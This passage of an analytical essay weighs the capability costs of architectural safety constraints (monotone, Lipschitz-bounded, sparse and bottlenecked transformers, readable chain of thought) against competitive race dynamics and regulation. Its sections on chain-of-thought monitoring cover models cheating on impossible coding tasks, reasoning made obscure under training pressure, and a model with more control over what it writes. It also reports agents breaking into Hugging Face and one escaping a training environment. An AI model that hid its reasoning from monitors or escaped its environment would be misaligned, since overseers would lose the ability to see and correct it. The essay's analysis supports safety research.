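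The most useful common measure is how much more compute the limited model needs to reach the same loss, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers over a wide range of compute budgets, and their fitted curve implies that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 13 percent. The monotone T5-small had a loss 15 percent above that of its ordinary copy, which by this rule corresponds to roughly a tenfold difference in compute. This estimate is little more than a guess, because the rule comes from training on web text from scratch and the T5 figures come from fine-tuning. But a gap that barely shows in summaries could still take much more compute to close.

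### Transformers with a limit on their slope

A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. LHCb's trigger networks have such a bound. In a language model, a low bound would limit how much a small change to a word's vector could alter the prediction.

Ordinary transformers have no bound on how much a small change in the input can change the output, because attention can shift by an unlimited amount. Even if each sublayer's output can change no more than its input, the residual connection doubles the bound by adding the input back, so 24 sublayers in a row raise it to about 17 million. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced the addition with a weighted average, rescaled the attention scores, removed normalization and capped the size of the weight matrices after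 every training step. These changes keep the bound low only while the vectors inside the network stay short, and the models that performed well needed longer vectors.

The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in web text that the model predicted correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
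| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

The constrained model needed four times as many tokens to match the ordinary model, and the resulting bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful guarantee. The factor of four depends on the baseline, a training recipe that enthusiasts have tuned for speed. Newhouse and colleagues had to remove several of its optimizations. An older public recipe needs 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss, about three times as many as the constrained model.

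Dividing every logit by a constant divides the bound by the same constant and leaves the model's first choice unchanged, as Newhouse and colleagues note. In exact arithmetic, the last model in the table could therefore be rescaled to a bound of 10 and keep its accuracy, so the low accuracy at that bound is not a representational loss. The rescaled model would be no more robust, because the gaps between its logits would shrink along with the bound. Robustness depends on the size of those gaps relative to the bound. Some loss is unavoidable here when swapping one word should reverse a confident answer, because the output then has to change a lot over the distance between two word vectors.

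The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is so high largely because Newhouse and colleagues calculate it by combining the worst case for every layer. Computing the exact sensitivity is too hard for large networks. The constrained model's largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it is probably far less sensitive than the bound allows.

Better training has already reduced how much performance small networks lose when their bounds are kept low. Newhouse and colleagues reached the same loss at lower bounds with Muon, a newer optimizer, than with the standard AdamW. An image classifier trained this way had a bound of 15 and matched the 45 percent accuracy of an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619. It also withstood larger changes to the images. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and a better loss than a public baseline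 (1.29 compared with 1.47), although the baseline may have been poorly tuned. But the bound rises quickly with depth, so success with three layers is weak evidence about large language models.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wanted networks whose connections a person can trace. They trained models to predict Python code, and at every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the part left in an ordinary model with the same loss.

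One such circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head carries its value to the end of the string. The circuit is easy to read even though it depends on the sign of a neuron's value, so a circuit does not need monotone parts to be legible.

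Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Part of this comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, roughly 16 times the 60 trillion performed by the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, so it could never match the density of an ordinary one. This is an engineering argument rather than a proof, but nobody has an obvious way around it.

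Other parts of the extra compute look avoidable. The training code still spends most of its compute multiplying by zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, skipping the zeros would reduce the work by a factor of 1,000, or about 60 after allowing for slower hardware. Training would gain less than this, because calculating the weight updates involves multiplying two dense matrices. Many neurons also die during training (they stop responding to any input), and better initialization might revive them.

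Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its loss and its legibility. But they have not been able to preserve legibility beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and longer training generally made the circuits larger. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the non-zero weights can be understood individually, which is rarely true in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues still expect that models of this kind will never match frontier models.

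### Forcing information through readable features

A model can also have ordinary weights and sparse activations. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a bottleneck before every feed-forward sublayer. The bottleneck rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a list with many more features than the vector has dimensions. The sublayer receives only this combination, so any information it uses must be represented by those features.

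They trained these models on 20 billion tokens, then trained ordinary models of the same size until the losses nearly matched. The last two rows show results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the ordinary model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Tokens for the bottleneck model | 20 billion | 20 billion |
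| Training time per token, relative to ordinary | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total training cost, relative to ordinary | about 14 | about 8 |
| HellaSwag, ordinary | 34.6% | 37.0% |
| HellaSwag, bottleneck | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The ratio falls from 14 to 8 as the model grows, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The ordinary models also received very little training by current standards, so the ratio might be different in a full-length run.

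Mack and colleagues reduced one part of the training overhead. The usual kind of bottleneck stores a learned direction for every feature, and fetching these directions from memory is slow. At 1.3 billion parameters, this bottleneck makes training 3.15 times slower per token. Their version calculates each direction from the feature's number on demand, which cuts the factor to 1.22. Training still takes seven to nine times as many tokens, which accounts for most of the total overhead.

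On an automated test of how easy features are to describe, the bottleneck's features scored worse than those from sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a finished model. But changing a model's answer took fewer edits to the bottleneck's features than to the autoencoders' features, which suggests that the model uses the bottleneck's features.

According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), interpretable designs typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Guide Labs, the company behind Madsen and colleagues' work, disputes that they must. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and is restricted at only one point, just before it calculates scores for the next words. A module there splits the model's internal vector into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 unnamed ones that emerge in training, and a remainder. The final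 step is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to each word's score.

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the concept module reduces performance. The smaller training budget could explain some or all of the gap, and Steerling also fills in masked tokens in blocks, while most of its peers write one token at a time.

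Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison at smaller sizes by training models with and without the module on the same data. They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale, but their fitted curves are weak evidence for this. For models that write one token at a time, the curves put the lowest achievable loss at 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it, and it is hard to see why a constraint would lower that limit. The smallest models probably distort the fit, since the module accounts for 89 percent of the model at 10 million parameters.

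A better reason to expect the module's overhead to shrink is that, for a fixed list of concepts, the module grows in proportion to the length of the vectors, while the rest of the model grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers. The module's share is 4 percent at 8 billion parameters and would be below 1 percent in the largest models. It would fall more slowly if more capable models needed a longer list.

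Guide Labs also let some information bypass the concepts, because the model did noticeably worse in tests when everything had to pass through them. The information that bypasses them accounts for about 12 percent of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's scores. The layers before the module are also unrestricted. In a network with monotone feed-forward sublayers, ordinary attention provides a similar way around the restriction.

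### Keeping the reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. They could instead pass vectors from one step to the next. A vector holds more information than a word, but nobody can read it. Requiring text therefore limits the architecture so that people or other models can check the reasoning.

The checks work fairly well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested models on tasks such as impossible coding problems, where the only way to pass the tests is to cheat, and had a second model look for signs of cheating. The full paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 95 percent scores 0.76, and one that guesses at random scores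 0.25. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions and answers alone. Longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

The most direct measurement comes from OpenAI, which trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because more of its work is in the text. However, the small model uses more compute per answer and is slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax varies between pairs of models, and OpenAI trained each model only once, so the results don't yield a reliable multiplier.

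Keeping a model's reasoning readable also restricts how it can be trained. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, write that OpenAI tries not to put strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. When researchers deliberately rewarded a model for obscure reasoning, its chains of thought first became much shorter and later consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues examined. A developer who avoids strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought gives up a possible way to improve the model, but the loss is hard to measure.

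The third cost is losing the benefit of reasoning in vectors, which so far has mainly been speed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that models that reason in vectors still do worse than those that reason in text, but take far fewer steps. In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such a model reached 97.0 percent on tasks that reward exploring many possibilities. But these models are hard to train. Without a carefully staged curriculum, the same model's accuracy on a logic test fell from 99.8 to 52.4 percent.

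Theory suggests that neither text nor vector reasoning will make the other redundant. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that vectors allow efficient parallel computation, while text allows a kind of approximate counting that uses random choices. A model limited to text therefore unavoidably loses some efficiency on problems that split into many parallel parts. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) runs a model's layers twice before each token and also has the model write out its reasoning. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate gains, so a developer who allows only text loses more than the benefit of the extra loop alone.

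According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running some layers repeatedly, and monitoring its chain of thought is substantially less effective than it was for the earlier Sol. Astra can do more than Sol without writing anything down and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI had previously welcomed the lack of such control in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now says that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." If stronger models need the text less, requiring them to use it will reduce their capabilities more as they improve.

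### How the costs compare

The next table puts the training costs into a common form. The last column is a rough conversion that uses the rule of 13 percent for every factor of ten, except for the Lipschitz bound of 10, where Newhouse and colleagues measured the loss directly. The models learned from different data, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Limit | Extra training compute for equal loss | Rise in loss at equal compute |
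|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound of 10 | never matched | 54% |
| Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ | about 4 times (tokens only) | 9% |
| One weight in a thousand | 100 to 1,000 times | 32–51% |
| Feature bottleneck, 205 million parameters | about 14 times | 17% |
| Feature bottleneck, 1.3 billion parameters | about 8 times | 13% |

The limit in the table that reduces performance least also guarantees the least. Steerling is not in the table because there is no comparable figure for it, but it also seems to reduce performance little and leaves most of the network unrestricted. The limits that reduce performance substantially apply to every layer.

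Monotone feed-forward sublayers also affect every layer, but the extra size they require has an upper bound. The copy of an ordinary transformer described earlier stores every coordinate twice and adds heads that restore the pairs. If vectors have length d and the feed-forward sublayer has 4d hidden neurons, a common choice, an ordinary layer has about 12d² weights, with 8d² in the feed-forward sublayer and 4d² in attention. In the copy, the feed-forward sublayer has 16d², the original heads have 8d², and the extra heads need at most another 8d². The total is at most about 32d², or about 2.7 times as many weights as in the ordinary layer.

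This calculation assumes that normalization does not interfere, and Cooper and colleagues' design is more restrictive than the copy. Still, if a monotone transformer needed ten times the compute, most of that would be used in training, and better methods might reduce it. The model would also avoid the hardware problem of weight-sparse models, because non-negative weights fill ordinary dense matrices. Once trained, it would run as fast as any other model of its size.

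## Whether a capability cost makes developers drop a safety constraint

Even a modest capability tax could doom a constraint such as monotone feed-forward sublayers, because developers compete. The argument has four steps:

1. The constraint makes a model less capable, or more expensive for the same capability.
2. Rivals that do without the constraint gain ground.
3. Customers and investors reward the more capable model.
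4. The developer drops the constraint, even if it would prefer that everyone kept it.

The measurements in the previous section support step 1 for most architectural limits. The later steps depend on how long the capability loss lasts, how far ahead the developer is, and what customers want besides capability.

### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers usually call this loss of capability the alignment tax. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano used the term for the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. He said researchers can reduce the tax by making aligned methods work better, or help developers accept it, for example through agreements among competitors.

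*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested simple alignment methods, such as a prompt that shows the model how a helpful and honest assistant behaves. The benefits grew with model size, and the methods did not make large models perform worse. But a prompt doesn't change the network, so this result is weak evidence about how constraining every layer would affect performance.

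In *Distinguishing Three Alignment Taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. The monotone T5-small had all three kinds, since its loss was higher, its initialization took extra work and its training started slowly.

Some of these costs shrink relative to the training budget as models grow. Suppose it takes $50 million to work out how to train monotone sublayers well. That adds 50 percent to the price of a $100 million training run, but only 0.5 percent to that of a $10 billion run. A constraint that always needs 20 percent more compute is equally burdensome at every size. In the worst case, the percentage of extra compute rises with model size, and nobody has trained monotone language models at enough sizes to rule that out.

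In a race, it helps to express a constraint's overhead as a delay. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, a constraint that needs four times the compute sets the company back by a year. An overhead of 20 percent sets it back by about 7 weeks. The copying construction for monotone transformers, with up to 2.7 times as many weights, would mean a delay of about 37 weeks, and the very rough tenfold estimate for the monotone T5-small would mean about 87 weeks.

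### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition. Each team has some capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it gave up, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

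Let Δ be the leader's lead in weeks, and t the delay from adopting every safety measure. If the leader adopts a share s of the measures, the follower can overtake only by adopting less than s − Δ/t. In the model, the share adopted is also the probability of avoiding disaster. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ/t to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

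s ≤ Δ / (t × e)

For a lead of 12 weeks, the next table shows the largest share of the safety measures that the leader can adopt without tempting the follower to overtake.

| Delay from full safety | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 37 weeks | 100% | 65% | 32% |
| 87 weeks | 55% | 28% | 14% |

If safety measures cause only a small delay, the leading developer can adopt all of them at any level of enmity. With a delay of 37 weeks and an enmity of 0.5, it adopts 65 percent of the measures and accepts a 35 percent chance of disaster.

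These figures assume that skipping all the measures makes disaster certain. If it led to disaster only one time in ten, the follower would risk less by overtaking and would be more tempted to try. The last column would then apply at all three levels of enmity, so the leader could adopt only as much safety as it could without losing its lead. In this model, a constraint is therefore harder to keep when the disaster it guards against is less likely.

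Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

In the model, developers race to a single finish line and only one wins. Real developers sell competing products for years, and a company that falls seven weeks behind loses only some of its customers. A temporary loss of capability is therefore easier to bear than it is in the model, but the harm from a permanent one can still accumulate.

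### What developers have given up so far

Developers have recently given up sizable amounts of research time and computing power for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, putting its largest planned run on hold and stopping many research jobs until they met stricter security rules. It also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

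The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It says this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Its closest rival, Anthropic, did not slow down. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

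Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its own next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. In the race model, a developer with a 12-week lead can absorb a six-week delay.

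These cases contradict the strong version of step 4, in which developers drop a safety constraint if they lose anything by keeping it. They are weaker evidence about whether developers would keep a lasting constraint, because the companies themselves reported what they gave up, and OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents. A pause is also temporary, while a constraint on the architecture reduces capability in every model that has it. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

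Competition has also weakened safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, but denied that the company was giving in to market incentives. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the behavior of the leader in the model, which uses its lead to take more safety precautions.

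OpenAI's safety framework, revised in 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). This provision permits OpenAI to weaken a safeguard but doesn't show that it has done so.

Readable reasoning is the closest example among architectural limits. With Astra, OpenAI gave up some of the safety benefit of reasoning in text and may have gained capability in return, though it is unclear how much competition influenced the decision.

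### When a constraint can pay for itself

Customers pay for models that do what they ask as well as for capability, but step 3 assumes that they reward capability and little else. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained on people's ratings of answers, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, a loss the paper calls an alignment tax, but mixing ordinary text back into the training removed much of it.

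Customers notice at once whether a model follows instructions, but they are less likely to notice that its summaries are harder for an attacker to disrupt by swapping words. A monotone constraint is easier to sell to buyers who need the guarantee itself, such as a lender that has to explain why it refused a loan. The constraint can even improve accuracy when the right answer is monotone and the data are noisy.

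For a general language model, the constraint could save money elsewhere. If it made the model reliable enough to halve the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, the savings would equal about 10 percent of the compute being monitored. That would cover a small overhead but not a 2.7-fold increase. Nobody has shown that monotone sublayers would allow any reduction in monitoring.

A developer could also use the constrained model only for risky requests. If that model costs 2.7 times as much to run and handles 5 percent of requests, the average cost of a request rises by 8.5 percent. OpenAI limits its monitoring costs in a similar way, by running cheap detectors on every token a model produces and more expensive investigators only on what the detectors flag. However, an attacker who gets past the part that decides which requests are risky reaches the unconstrained model. Microsoft avoids this problem in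 its malware detection by running monotone and ordinary models side by side, but that works for a yes-or-no alarm and not for writing an answer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks market forces can favor safety more broadly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and the practices that attract recruits may not be the expensive ones.

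Investors did not obviously object to the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the same essay proposed rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

### Rules that bind everyone

If every developer has to accept the same loss of capability, none can gain an advantage by avoiding it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated. The article quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that developers must coordinate to slow down.

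Amodei wants a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. Its willingness to wait longer if its rivals must do the same is what the race argument predicts.

Amodei's outline for legislation also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and a way to pace frontier development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An American law alone would not address competition with those states, so he also wants coordination with China.

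Such a law is far from certain to pass. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

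The companies' lobbying is less clear-cut than their essays. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when catastrophic risks are imminent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that Fortune (2026) describes as lobbying for policies friendly to the AI industry. Seven months after that report, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for shared limits on AI.

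### The proposal to cap perplexity

In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. They also defend commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. Constantin points out that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

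They suggest measuring perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the week before. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Armstrong and colleagues' argument implies that such openness could make the race more dangerous unless it comes with an enforceable limit.

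Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes these drawbacks.

The most basic drawback is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is less capable.

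Developers could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A cap would also lead them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

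Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast capability could still improve under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for those models, especially once developers had responded to a cap by putting all their effort into other methods.

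### Limits on capability and limits on architecture

These proposals either limit how capable a model may be or specify what a developer must show before continuing. None requires a particular architecture. A requirement to use monotone sublayers would restrict how developers build a model, however capable it is.

A cap on capability could nevertheless make an architectural constraint easier to keep. Suppose every company must stop training at the same loss, and an ordinary model reaches it for $1 billion. If a monotone model needs 2.7 times the compute, its developer pays $2.7 billion and takes longer, but its rivals cannot use their cheaper training to reach a lower loss. They could still spend the savings on reinforcement learning, which is the gap that Kaplan describes. The monotone model would also cost more to run if it had to be larger.

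Regulators could try to require the architecture directly. An inspector with access to the weights can easily check that none of them is negative, but would also have to check whether attention supplies complements to the monotone parts. One experiment on a model with 60 million parameters is also too little evidence to justify writing a design into law.

A rule about outcomes gives companies more freedom to choose how to comply. US credit law, for example, does not require monotone networks, but Equifax chose them as one way to meet its requirements. A duty of care could similarly lead AI developers to use monotone sublayers, if these turn out to prevent harms for which the developers are liable.

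Without such a demand, a developer could easily abandon the constraint. Non-negative weights are a special case of ordinary ones, so the developer can take a trained monotone model, stop enforcing the signs and continue training from the same weights. Users might not notice, so a developer who wants to reassure others that the constraint is still in place would have to let outsiders inspect each new version.
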